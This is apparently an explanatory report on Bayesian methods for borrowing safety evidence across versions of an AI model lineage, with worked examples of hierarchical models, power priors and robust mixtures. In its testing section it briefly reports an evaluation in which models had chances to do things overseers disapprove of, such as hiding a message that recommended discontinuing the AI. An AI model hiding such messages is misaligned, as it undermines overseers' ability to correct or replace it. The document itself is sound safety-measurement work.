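# Pooling safety evidence across versions of an AI model

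## Why safety evidence runs short when models are replaced quickly

Pooling safety evidence means using evidence about earlier releases of a product to help judge the safety of the current one. Regulators of medical devices, drugs and vaccines already do this in several ways. Whether to do the same for AI models is a newer question. It arises because developers replace their models every few months, often before anyone has observed a model long enough to estimate how rarely it does something harmful.

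A version is one released model with fixed weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output) and fixed safeguards. Changing either makes a new version, so replacing the filter that screens replies creates one even if the weights and the name on the website stay the same. A lineage is a run of successive versions from one developer that share design, data, training methods or weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus models form a lineage, assuming the company carried data and methods from each one to the next. In EU law, one "model" can contain several versions. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, whatever the original provider does to a model after one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) belongs to the same model's lifecycle.

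### What a clean record can show

Suppose a version has gone through *n* uses and nobody has seen the harmful event in question. The true rate need not be zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well. If the chance of the event in one use is *p*, the chance of no event in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper end of the 95% range:

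$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when they reported no cases of a complication. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the absence of such cases was compatible with a true rate of 0.4% to 12%. The approximation is good for *n* above 30, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

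Showing that a harmful event happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses takes a minimum of about 300,000 uses without such an event. A version whose true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 uses without one. A test plan that allows one event needs about 474,000 uses.

Failure rates this low matter because models handle so many queries. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the chance of failure per query (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). At 10 million queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means an average of 100 failures a day.

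Testing before release falls well short of these numbers. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 23 language models through 11 simulated work settings. Each setting gave the model a chance to do something its human overseers would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. In their first attempts the researchers typically saw no cases, and they had to rework the settings to provoke some. They collected over 600,000 samples, an average of roughly 2,400 for each model in each setting. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 2,400 samples would still be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 800. Because the scenarios were tuned to tempt a model, that figure would not convert into a rate per ordinary use. Users also send more requests, and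 more varied ones, than testers do, and so, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes, a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still turn up after release.

Safety evidence can run short even for a popular model, which may handle 300,000 requests in an hour, because few of those requests count as evidence. A person or a reliable classifier has to check whether the event occurred, and if the check catches only half of all events, the number of uses needed doubles. The harm must also be possible in the use being counted. If the harm concerns people in a mental health crisis, and one conversation in a thousand involves such a person, getting 300,000 relevant conversations takes 300 million in all. Uses are not independent when one customer sends the same request ten thousand times. And some harms take weeks or months to become apparent.

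Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025) and Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 came in between, which makes five replacements in 302 days, or one every 60 days on average. If a harm takes three months to surface, the model's successor is usually out before the first complete records are in. Old versions stay available for a while, and Anthropic's list of the models it still offers, *Model deprecations*, gives 22 January 2027 as the retirement date for Opus 4.5. But evidence that arrives by then is about a model that most people have reason to leave. After retirement, requests to the old model fail, and Anthropic lists the loss of comparative studies among the downsides.

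### Starting afresh, lumping together, or borrowing in part

An analyst assessing a new version can ignore the evidence from earlier versions, count it in full as if all the versions were one product, or give it partial weight. To see how much the choice matters, suppose four earlier versions each have 75,000 checked uses with no harmful event, and the new version has 5,000, also with none.

Starting afresh gives an upper bound of 3 in 5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. This bound reflects the new version's own record but ignores 300,000 observations of closely related versions. It also makes comparisons misleading. Each older version has a bound of 1 in 25,000, so the new one looks fifteen times worse even though none of the five has ever produced an event. Eypasch and colleagues warned that a wide bound from a small series does not mean a higher true risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have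 been Observed* makes the related criticism that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, and that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds or compare them with estimates made another way. Starting afresh also creates an awkward incentive to leave faults alone, because a developer that repairs one loses its long record and has to count from zero again.

Lumping everything together gives 305,000 clean uses and a bound just under 1 in 100,000, so the new version passes, almost entirely on its predecessors' record. Suppose its true rate is 1 in 5,000, twenty times the limit, because something went wrong in training. It has a 37% chance of producing no event in its first 5,000 uses, and it would then pass as safe on the pooled total. Lumping can also be unfair to the new version, because events caused by a fault that the developer has removed still count against it.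 Real versions seem to differ, and a single figure for the lineage would hide any such difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse, and as more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads).

Borrowing only part of the earlier evidence gives a much tighter bound than starting afresh and relies much less on earlier versions than lumping does. If each earlier use counts as a tenth of a current one, the new version has the equivalent of 35,000 uses and a bound of about 1 in 11,700. This bound can still be wrong. For the faulty version with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, it would be below the real rate, though by a smaller margin than with lumping. Nothing in the example justifies a tenth rather than a half or a hundredth.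 Partial pooling uses a statistical model that gives each version its own rate and bases the discount on the observed differences between versions, but those differences are hard to measure with only a handful of versions.

### Priors, posteriors and exchangeability

Borrowing starts with a prior, which is the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to an unknown rate before taking the current data into account. The posterior is the distribution afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) illustrates both with the rate of a serious adverse event. The prior favors low rates but leaves a 38% chance that the rate is above 0.4. After one of ten patients has the event, the posterior chance of a rate above 0.4 is about 4%. The posterior from one analysis can serve as the prior for the next. For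 example, the posterior for Opus 5 could become the prior for Opus 5.5, once the analyst had widened it to allow for the changes between them.

Starting afresh with each version is less neutral than it looks. A flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so a harmful event in more than half of all uses is as plausible as one in fewer than half. After *n* clean uses, the posterior from that prior puts 95% of its probability below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n*+1)), which is almost exactly 3/*n*. The rule of three therefore gives the same answer as starting from a flat prior, and nobody who has watched four earlier versions run cleanly for 300,000 uses would hold that prior about the fifth. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using the available information openly in such cases: "It is better to be candid than conservative". This advice assumes that the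 prior is chosen in good faith, but a developer with a release date to meet has reasons to choose one that makes the model look safer.

How much earlier evidence should count depends on exchangeability, which means having no information, before seeing the data, about which version's rate is higher or lower. The rates can still differ. In the FDA's example, two past trials had adverse event rates of 0.05 and 0.07. A planned third trial is exchangeable with them if nobody has reason to expect its rate to fall below, between or above those two.

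Borrowing makes a weaker assumption than lumping. Lumping assumes that a use of Opus 5 is exchangeable with a use of Opus 5.5, as if it made no difference which model answered. Borrowing keeps each version's uses in their own group and assumes only that the versions' underlying rates are exchangeable. The FDA prefers the weaker assumption because it considers patients from an earlier study rarely exchangeable with those in the current one.

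Even the weaker assumption, exchangeability, is hard to justify for AI models. It requires having no prior reason to expect one version to behave better than another, but developers train new versions to behave better and announce that they do. New abilities and tools may also make behavior worse. The FDA allows for a statistical model that adjusts for known differences and treats what remains as exchangeable, but this works only if someone can say how large the known differences are.

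### Capability and propensity

So far "safety evidence" has meant the rate at which a model does something harmful. Much AI testing instead checks whether a model is able to do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it could. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to examine both capabilities and propensities.

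More capability helps with a task, or at least never hurts, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

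Evidence about capability probably carries forward only when it shows that a model can do something. If Opus 4.5 could do something dangerous, it is prudent to assume that Opus 5.5 can too, but a finding that Opus 4.5 could not do it offers little reassurance about Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 more than doubled the performance of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one software engineering test, and the two models came out about two months apart.

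Propensities have no such built-in direction, and they can shift even when the weights stay the same. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raised and lowered models' risk aversion, among other traits, just by changing the instructions in the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues found that some of the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour came from whether the instructions gave the model a goal, discouraged acting against human wishes, or told it to act independently. A propensity measured in an earlier version is therefore evidence about that version under those instructions. It may carry over well if the developer kept the same training recipe and safeguards, but it may carry over badly after an update that looks minor. The rule of three and the calculations built on it concern rates per use, so they apply mainly to propensities.

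### How other fields carry evidence forward

Medicine has three ways of applying evidence from one product to related ones. Statistical borrowing combines data on earlier products with less data on the current one, as makers of medical devices do with previous generations of a device. Regulators can require a class-wide warning on every product in a group based on evidence from some or all of them, as the FDA did for antidepressants in 2004. They can also approve an updated product largely on evidence from the original, which they do for influenza and COVID-19 vaccines when the strain changes.

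These routes require different kinds of proof. A regulator can issue a class-wide warning without estimating the newest product's own rate, and a warning that is too broad leads to unneeded caution. Approving an update on old evidence extends reassurance to a product that few people have used, so someone must first show that the change was small in the respects that matter. Statistical borrowing can support either reassurance or alarm, and it requires quantifying how much successive products differ.

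## How a hierarchical model shares evidence between versions

A hierarchical model replaces the arbitrary discount of a tenth in the earlier example with one that depends on how much the versions differ. It has one level for the noise in each version's record and another for the variation between versions:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i,\ s_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

Here *N*(*a*, *b*) is a normal distribution with mean *a* and variance *b*. For version *i*, θ_i is the logarithm of the true harm rate and y_i is the logarithm of the rate that auditors observed. The sampling variance s_i² describes how far chance could have moved the observed value from the true one. μ is the average log rate in the lineage, and τ is the between-version spread, the standard deviation of the true log rates. The right-hand formula is the exchangeability assumption in mathematical form, since every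 version's rate comes from the same distribution whatever its place in the sequence. (Models for ordered versions add a trend.)

Harm rates are compared on a log scale so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large changes. If a version has produced *E* rare events, chance typically moves that count by about √*E*, which is a proportion 1/√*E* of the total. A small proportional error in a rate is an error of about the same size in its logarithm, so the sampling variance s² is about 1/*E*. With 25 events the standard deviation is 0.2, or roughly 20% either way. The number of conversations affects this variance only through the number of events.

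Values of τ are easier to judge as ratios. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) report that two rates drawn at random differ by a median factor of 1.10 when τ is 0.1, 1.61 when it is 0.5 and 2.60 when it is 1. They also cite a rough scale for comparisons of medical treatments, from a textbook by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, on which a τ of 0.1 to 0.5 is "reasonable", 0.5 to 1 is "fairly high" and anything above 1 is "fairly extreme".

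### A worked example

In an invented example, auditors checked 10,000 conversations from each of three old versions of a model and found 20, 30 and 24 harmful replies, which are rates of 0.20%, 0.30% and 0.24%. They have checked only 1,000 conversations from the new version and found 4 harmful replies, a rate of 0.40%. Based on the new version's data alone, the log of its rate has a sampling variance of 1/4, which gives a 95% interval for the rate from 0.15% to 1.07%.

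Assume for now that τ is 0.3. The analyst begins by averaging the old versions, with weights that allow for both sampling noise and real differences:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i\, y_i}{\sum w_i} = -6.01$$

That corresponds to a rate of 0.245%. The three weights are nearly equal (7.1, 8.1 and 7.6), even though one version has 50% more events than another, because τ² (0.09) is larger than all three sampling variances. Counting events more precisely would therefore not change the weights much.

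The old versions therefore predict a log rate of −6.01 for the new one. The variance of that prediction has two parts, because the new version may differ from the average and the average is itself uncertain:

$$v = \tau^2 + \frac{1}{\sum w_i} = 0.09 + 0.044 = 0.134$$

The last step combines the prediction with the new version's own result, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

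$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat\mu/v + y_{\text{new}}/s_{\text{new}}^2}{1/v + 1/s_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{7.48 \times (-6.01) + 4 \times (-5.52)}{7.48 + 4} = -5.84$$

The estimate converts back to 0.29%. The total precision of 11.48 gives a variance of 0.087 and a 95% interval from 0.16% to 0.52%. The same steps with other values of τ give the following results.

| τ | Median ratio between two versions | Estimate for the new version | 95% interval | Conversations borrowed |
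|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lumping) | 1.00 | 0.26% | 0.21–0.32% | 18,500 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.26% | 0.19–0.35% | 9,290 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.29% | 0.16–0.52% | 1,870 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.33% | 0.15–0.69% | 720 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 0.37% | 0.15–0.91% | 190 |
| No borrowing | – | 0.40% | 0.15–1.07% | 0 |

Going from no borrowing to τ = 0.3 halves the upper end of the interval but hardly moves the lower end. The old evidence here almost entirely serves to make the higher, more worrying values less plausible.

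The estimate falls from 0.40% to 0.29% because an unusual result from a small sample is probably partly luck. Reynolds (2026) encountered this in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* when comparing AI models as graders of other models' replies. One effect stood out, but hierarchical pooling moved it most of the way to the group average, and its interval then included zero. Reynolds also argues that a change of version creates a new object of study, so applying an earlier behavioural result to the new version needs a separate justification. In the hierarchical model, that justification has to support both exchangeability and the value of τ, since the arithmetic doesn't establish either.

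The formulas above fail for a version with no harmful replies, because zero has no logarithm. The approximation is rough even with four events, for which an exact calculation gives the new version's own interval as 0.11% to 1.02%. Modeling the event counts directly, while keeping the upper level of the model, solves both problems. If the new version had produced no harmful replies in its 1,000 conversations, then with τ at 0.3 the estimate would be about 0.19% and the upper 95% bound about 0.32%, slightly higher than the 0.30% from the rule of three. The bound is higher because the three predecessors had rates of 0.20% to 0.30%, so the new version's clean record is probably partly luck.

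### How many conversations the old evidence is worth

The last column of the table uses a formula from the FDA guidance for effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = n \times \frac{V_1}{V_2}$$

*n* is the size of the new sample, V₁ the variance of the estimate without borrowing and V₂ the variance with it. At τ = 0.3 this comes to 1,000 × 0.25 / 0.0871, or about 2,870 conversations. Subtracting the 1,000 real ones leaves 1,870 borrowed. At τ = 1 the borrowed number is about 190. The 30,000 old conversations therefore count at about 6% of face value in one case and 0.6% in the other. (Lumping yields 18,500 rather than 30,000 because the formula measures information in events, and the old versions produced fewer events per conversation.)

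When the borrowed number exceeds the size of the new sample, the FDA considers that a sign that the prior may be too informative. At τ = 0.3 the example fails this check by a wide margin, and τ would need to be about 0.42 to pass. The FDA suggests moving the prior for the variance between studies towards higher values or ruling out values below some minimum.

Most newly released AI models would fail the check if it were applied strictly, because evidence is borrowed when a model has little of its own. But the amount borrowed stays the same as audits of the new version continue. If the new version's observed rate held at 0.4%, its own evidence would exceed the borrowed evidence after about 1,870 conversations. It therefore seems sensible to treat a failed check as a reason to keep auditing rather than as a ban on the analysis.

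Röver and Friede (2020) are less worried about old data swamping new. In *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, they show that the new study's share of the final estimate has a lower limit, which an analyst can calculate in advance. In the example, at τ = 0.3, the new version supplies 3% of the conversations but gets 35% of the weight. But that protection depends on τ. When τ is zero, the new version's share drops to 5%, and an analyst who wants a favourable answer can get close to 5% by choosing a prior that keeps τ small.

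### The ceiling on what old data can add

The variance of the prediction was τ² plus the uncertainty in the lineage average. More old data can shrink the uncertainty in the average to nothing, but τ² remains. A record of *E* events has a variance of 1/*E*, so a prediction whose variance is at least τ² can never be worth more than

$$E_{\max} = \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

events. At τ = 0.3 that is about 11 events, and at τ = 1 it is a single event. Röver and colleagues give the general form, (σ/τ)², where σ is the standard deviation attached to one unit of data. For a log rate counted in events, σ is 1.

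Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited old versions with unlimited data on each. With *k* old versions, they can contribute at most *k*/(*k* + 1) of the ceiling. At τ = 0.3, one old version is worth at most 5.6 events and three are worth at most 8.3. The 74 events in the example are already worth 7.5, so auditing millions more old conversations would add less than one event's worth of information, about as much as 200 more conversations with the new version.

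Discounts this large also occur with real medical data. Röver and colleagues reanalyse four trials in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, to predict how many patients on placebo would go into remission in a fifth trial. The four trials had 363 placebo patients in total, but the prediction carried only about as much information as data from 21 patients.

The ceiling seldom matters for very rare harms. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, eleven events correspond to 1.1 million uses, far more than the 300,000 clean uses in the earlier example. The lack of data from old versions is the tighter limit in that case.

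### Why a few versions reveal little about τ

So far τ has been an assumption. Auditors could in principle estimate it from the data, because any variation between versions beyond what chance would explain must come from differences in their true rates. But four versions provide only four rates to compare. Even if auditors knew all four exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the sample standard deviation of those rates. The ceiling depends on the square of τ, so its highest and lowest plausible values would differ by a factor of about 43.

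In practice, sampling noise also blurs the rates. The four observed rates in the example vary about as much as they would if every version had the same true rate, so the best-fitting value of τ is zero. An analyst who plugged in that value would pool the versions completely without having decided to. Yet the data are only 1.7 times as likely under τ = 0 as under τ = 0.3, and about ten times as likely under τ = 0.3 as under τ = 1. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that data can never rule out a spread of zero in a model of this kind.

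AI testers already use hierarchical models in a setting where this difficulty is much smaller. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once its results are precise enough. The tool partially pools results across the questions in a test, usually for one model and one task at a time. In trials with about 200 questions per test, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. Two hundred questions provide a good deal of evidence about how much questions vary. The equations are much the same for a lineage with three old versions, but three versions provide far less evidence about how much versions vary.

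### Choosing a prior for τ

When the data are this weak, the prior for τ strongly influences the result. Two common choices are the half-normal and the half-Cauchy. The half-normal is the right-hand side of a bell curve centred on zero, so it favours small spreads and makes very large ones extremely unlikely. The half-Cauchy also peaks at zero but has a much thicker tail. Each has a scale that sets its width.

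Gelman's example concerns coaching for the SAT, the American college admissions test, in eight schools. He judged that a spread above 100 points in the true effects was unrealistic. With all eight schools, a uniform prior (every positive spread equally likely) gave sensible estimates of the spread, mostly below 20 points. With only three of the schools, it left substantial probability on implausibly large values. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 removed most of that excess. Gelman recommends starting with the uniform prior but expects problems with fewer than about five groups, where he prefers the half-Cauchy and related priors. He advises against the inverse-gamma prior, which was popular at the time, because its results can depend heavily on a setting that users assume hardly matters.

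This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's guidance that analysts may put a non-informative prior on the variation between studies because they ordinarily have no better one. With one old version and one new one, a uniform prior on τ implies an infinite spread and no borrowing. Elsewhere in the same document, the FDA acknowledges that with only two studies the prior for the variance may have to be fairly precise.

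Later advice has moved towards thinner tails. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) proposed the half-Cauchy as a general default. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reports a shift to a half-normal with a scale of 1. For odds ratios on the log scale, *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) considers either a half-Cauchy or a half-normal reasonable, with a scale of 0.5. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) calls the choice of prior critical when there are few studies, and uses half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1. The half-normal with a scale of 0.5 has a median of 0.34 and a 95% range from 0.016 to 1.12, so it covers versions ranging from nearly identical to very different.

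In the running example, the choice of prior on τ barely affects the central estimate, which stays between 0.26% and 0.29% under every prior tried here. It has a larger effect on the chance that the new version's true harm rate exceeds the limit the developer must meet, here taken to be 0.5%. That chance is about 33% without borrowing. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 lowers it to 0.06%, scales of 0.5 and 1 give about 3% and 5%, and a uniform prior gives about 7%. Replacing the half-normal of scale 0.5 with a half-Cauchy of the same scale still gives about 3%. The scale matters far more than the shape, as Röver and colleagues also found when they varied both.

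For comparisons between a treatment and a control, their paper generally suggests a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 on the log scale. For the placebo remission rates they doubled the scale to 1, because raw rates vary more between trials than treatment effects do. Harm rates from audited conversations are also raw rates, and they depend on who used each version, what those people asked for and how strictly the auditors judged the replies. The wider prior therefore looks like the better starting point for AI models, unless the developer has run every version on the same prompts with the same graders. Medical statisticians can also check their choice of scale against thousands of past analyses. One survey of the Cochrane database of medical reviews put the median τ for log odds ratios at 0.28 and the 95th percentile at 1.16. A similar collection of harm rates across many AI lineages would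 do more to settle which scale to use for AI models than further argument about the shape of the prior.

Röver and colleagues say that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because it leads to less borrowing and wider intervals. In safety work this holds only when the old versions look better than the new one. In the variant with no harmful replies in 1,000 conversations, raising τ from 0.3 to 1 lowers the upper bound from 0.32% to about 0.24%, because the old versions' worse records count for less. An analyst should therefore report results for several scales and not assume that the widest is the most cautious.

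The FDA describes hierarchical models as borrowing less when the current results differ from earlier ones. They do so only because a surprising result raises the estimate of τ, and with few versions the estimate may not rise enough. If τ is fixed, the model can't make this adjustment. If the new version had given 12 harmful replies in 1,000 conversations, a model with τ fixed at 0.3 would estimate its rate at 0.65%, with an interval from 0.42% to 1.02%, which excludes the observed rate of 1.2%. Power priors and robust mixtures handle such conflicts more directly.

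## Giving old evidence less weight when the new version disagrees

Statisticians speak of prior-data conflict when earlier evidence and current data disagree by more than chance can plausibly explain. In the running example, the three old versions gave 74 harmful replies in 30,000 conversations, or 0.247%. If the new version had the same rate, nearly a quarter of 1,000-conversation audits would have four or more harmful replies, so 4 is unremarkable. Only about one audit in 90,000 would have twelve or more. An analyst would want to borrow heavily from the old data if the audit had 4 harmful replies and hardly at all if it had 12.

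### Power priors

The simplest approach discounts the old data by a chosen factor. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, raise the likelihood of the old data (the probability of those data for each possible rate θ) to a power between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\, \pi_0(\theta)$$

*D*₀ is the old data, *a*₀ is the weight, and π₀ is the prior the analyst held before seeing any data. A weight of 1 pools the old and new data fully, and a weight of 0 discards the old data. For event counts, the power multiplies both the events and the conversations by *a*₀. A weight of 0.1 turns 74 events in 30,000 conversations into 7.4 in 3,000. Adding the new version's 4 events in 1,000 conversations gives 11.4 in 4,000, or 0.285%.

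That is close to the 0.29% from the hierarchical model with τ at 0.3, because the 74 old events likewise count as only about 7.5 in that model. *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) works out this correspondence in general. Choosing a weight also means choosing a between-version spread, so a developer who proposes a weight of 0.5 should be able to defend the small spread it implies.

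The trouble with a fixed weight is that it stays the same whatever the new data show. With 12 harmful replies in 1,000, the same calculation gives 19.4 in 4,000, or about 0.49%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.29% to 0.72%. The audit observed 1.2%. (The hierarchical model with τ fixed at 0.3 gave 0.65% for the same data. On the log scale the 12 new events outweigh the 7.5 borrowed ones, whereas the power prior sets 1,000 new conversations against 3,000 borrowed ones.)

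Any weight above 0.092 on the old evidence brings the estimate for this version below the 0.5% limit, even though this version's own rate is more than double the limit. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, describes this kind of check, which finds how much borrowing a favourable conclusion needs, as a tipping-point analysis. A weight of 0.1 is just enough here, but I doubt many readers of a safety report would guess that from "discounted by 90%".

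An analyst can instead put a prior on the weight *a*₀ and update it with the data. Ibrahim and Chen did this with two trials of the AIDS drug zidovudine, using 823 patients from the older trial to help analyse 183 in the newer one. The average weight after seeing the data ranged from 0.02 to 0.53, depending on the prior. The interval for the treatment effect excluded zero only when the average weight was 0.53. They recommend trying several priors rather than relying on one.

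Later versions, called modified power priors, add a scaling constant that is mathematically necessary when the weight is unknown. In the running example, a uniform prior on the weight has a mean of 0.5. Finding 4 harmful replies leaves that mean almost unchanged, because the result is about equally likely under every weight from 0.05 to 1. Finding 12 lowers the mean to about 0.04 and gives an estimate of roughly 0.9%. So the learned weight responds to a large conflict, but in the ordinary case it mostly reflects the prior. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, also try priors that favour weights near 0 or 1, which makes the switch between borrowing old evidence and discarding it sharper.

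### Commensurate priors

Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues (2011), in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*, model the difference between old and new directly. The new log rate has a prior centred on the old one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \mid \theta_{\text{old}} \sim N(\theta_{\text{old}},\ \eta^2)$$

A small η means the old and new versions' rates are probably close, so the old record gets a lot of weight. The basic method assumes that all old versions share a single rate, and the analyst needs a prior for η.

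An analyst could skip that prior and plug in the best-fitting η. With 4 harmful replies, the gap between old and new is no bigger than sampling noise would produce, so the best-fitting η is zero. The method then pools the old and new data as if they came from one version, and the estimate is 0.25%. With 12, the best-fitting η is about 1.55 and the estimate is 1.14%, close to the new version's own rate. The second estimate is sensible, but accepting the first means treating a lack of evidence for a difference as proof that there is none, which is the same mistake as plugging in a τ of zero.

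A proper prior on η softens this, but one old average and one new rate can add very little information about η. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, warn that treating old and new data as fully alike can badly distort error rates when the old data are biased. Bennett and colleagues point out that when the analyst fits both rates jointly, the new data pull the old estimate towards them. The two then look more alike, and the model gives the old data more weight. Holding the old estimate fixed avoids this.

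### Robust mixtures

When statisticians use a hierarchical model's prediction as the prior for a new study, they call it a meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. In the example it is centred on 0.245%, with a variance of 0.134 on the log scale. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, mix it with a vague prior that allows the new study to be quite unlike the old ones:

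$$\pi(\theta_{\text{new}}) = w\,\pi_{\text{MAP}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two parts as competing models and the weight on the vague part as the analyst's "skepticism". Take *w* = 0.8, and give the vague part the same centre but a variance of 4, so that its 95% range runs from about 0.005% to 12%. After the audit, the weight on the old evidence becomes

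$$w' = \frac{w\,m_{\text{MAP}}}{w\,m_{\text{MAP}} + (1-w)\,m_{\text{vague}}}$$

where each *m* is the probability density that one part assigned to the observed result. The density comes from a normal distribution whose variance is that part's own variance plus the sampling variance of the new result. For 4 harmful replies, the MAP part's density is about 2.5 times the vague part's, so *w*′ rises to 0.91. For 12, the vague part's density is about 56 times the MAP part's, and *w*′ falls to 0.07. The final estimate averages the results from the two parts on the log scale, using *w*′ and 1 − *w*′ as weights.

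| Harmful replies in 1,000 | Power prior, weight 0.1 | Robust mixture | Final weight on old evidence in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29% | 0.30% | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.34% | 0.40% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.57% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.44% | 0.84% | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.49% | 1.12% | 0.07 |

With 4 harmful replies, the two methods agree. With 12, the mixture gives 1.12%, with an interval from about 0.57% to 2.0%. The whole interval is above the 0.5% limit, so the version fails. The weights come from the log-scale approximation used earlier. Using the counts themselves gives a last weight of about 0.12, which is still a steep fall.

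The settings need care. Making the vague part vaguer causes the mixture to borrow more, even though it may seem the safer choice. Raising the variance from 4 to 100 triples the weight on the old evidence after 12 harmful replies, to 0.21. A distribution this wide spreads its probability over implausible rates and leaves very little for any particular result, including 1.2%. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) studies how the two settings interact. *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates* (2024) adds that the analyst fixes *w* in advance and has to tune it by simulation to control bias and type I error (here, passing an unsafe version).

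The mixture also gives the old evidence less weight when the new version does better than expected. If the audit finds no harmful replies in 1,000, a calculation from the counts lowers that weight to about 0.61, because two or three would be expected from the old versions' record. This is an odd default for a safety assessment, since it reduces the influence of the worse old record when the new version may have been lucky.

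### When an old version is the odd one out

The robust mixture allows only for the new version being an outlier, but an old version may be the outlier instead. Suppose one of the three old versions had produced 120 harmful replies instead of 30, because of a fault that the developer later repaired. The estimated τ would rise from zero to about 1. At that spread, even unlimited old data provide only as much information as a single event, so the faulty version would also greatly reduce the weight given to the other two.

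Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2016), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, let every group leave. Applied to versions, their exchangeable/non-exchangeable mixture is

$$\theta_j \sim p_j\,N(\mu,\ \tau^2) + (1-p_j)\,N(m_j,\ v_j)$$

With probability *p*ⱼ, version *j* belongs to the family and shares its average μ and spread τ. Otherwise, it has a separate prior with mean *m*ⱼ and variance *v*ⱼ, and no information passes between it and the other versions. The faulty version would probably fall outside the family, so τ would stay small for the rest. In the original example, where the three old versions agree, the result would be similar to the robust mixture's.

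The drawback is that the analyst has to supply a probability and a separate prior for every version. With three old versions, the data can show that one is five times worse than the others, but if there are only two and they disagree, the counts can't show which is the exception. In that case, knowing that the developer found and fixed a fault helps more than refining the statistical model.

Viele would rather borrow from studies with a small known bias and little variation than from perfectly exchangeable studies that vary a lot, because the benefit of borrowing depends on how close the studies are. The same seems true of AI versions. Steady improvement from one version to the next breaks exchangeability, but if the steps are small, the old record is still a good guide.

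### Moderate conflict in small samples

All of these methods use the new data to detect a conflict, but those data are scarce, which is why the analyst wanted to borrow from the old evidence. In the table's row for 6 harmful replies, the new version's observed rate is 0.6%, more than twice the old average and above the limit. Yet the weight on the old evidence ends at 0.81, almost where it started, and the estimate of 0.40% passes.

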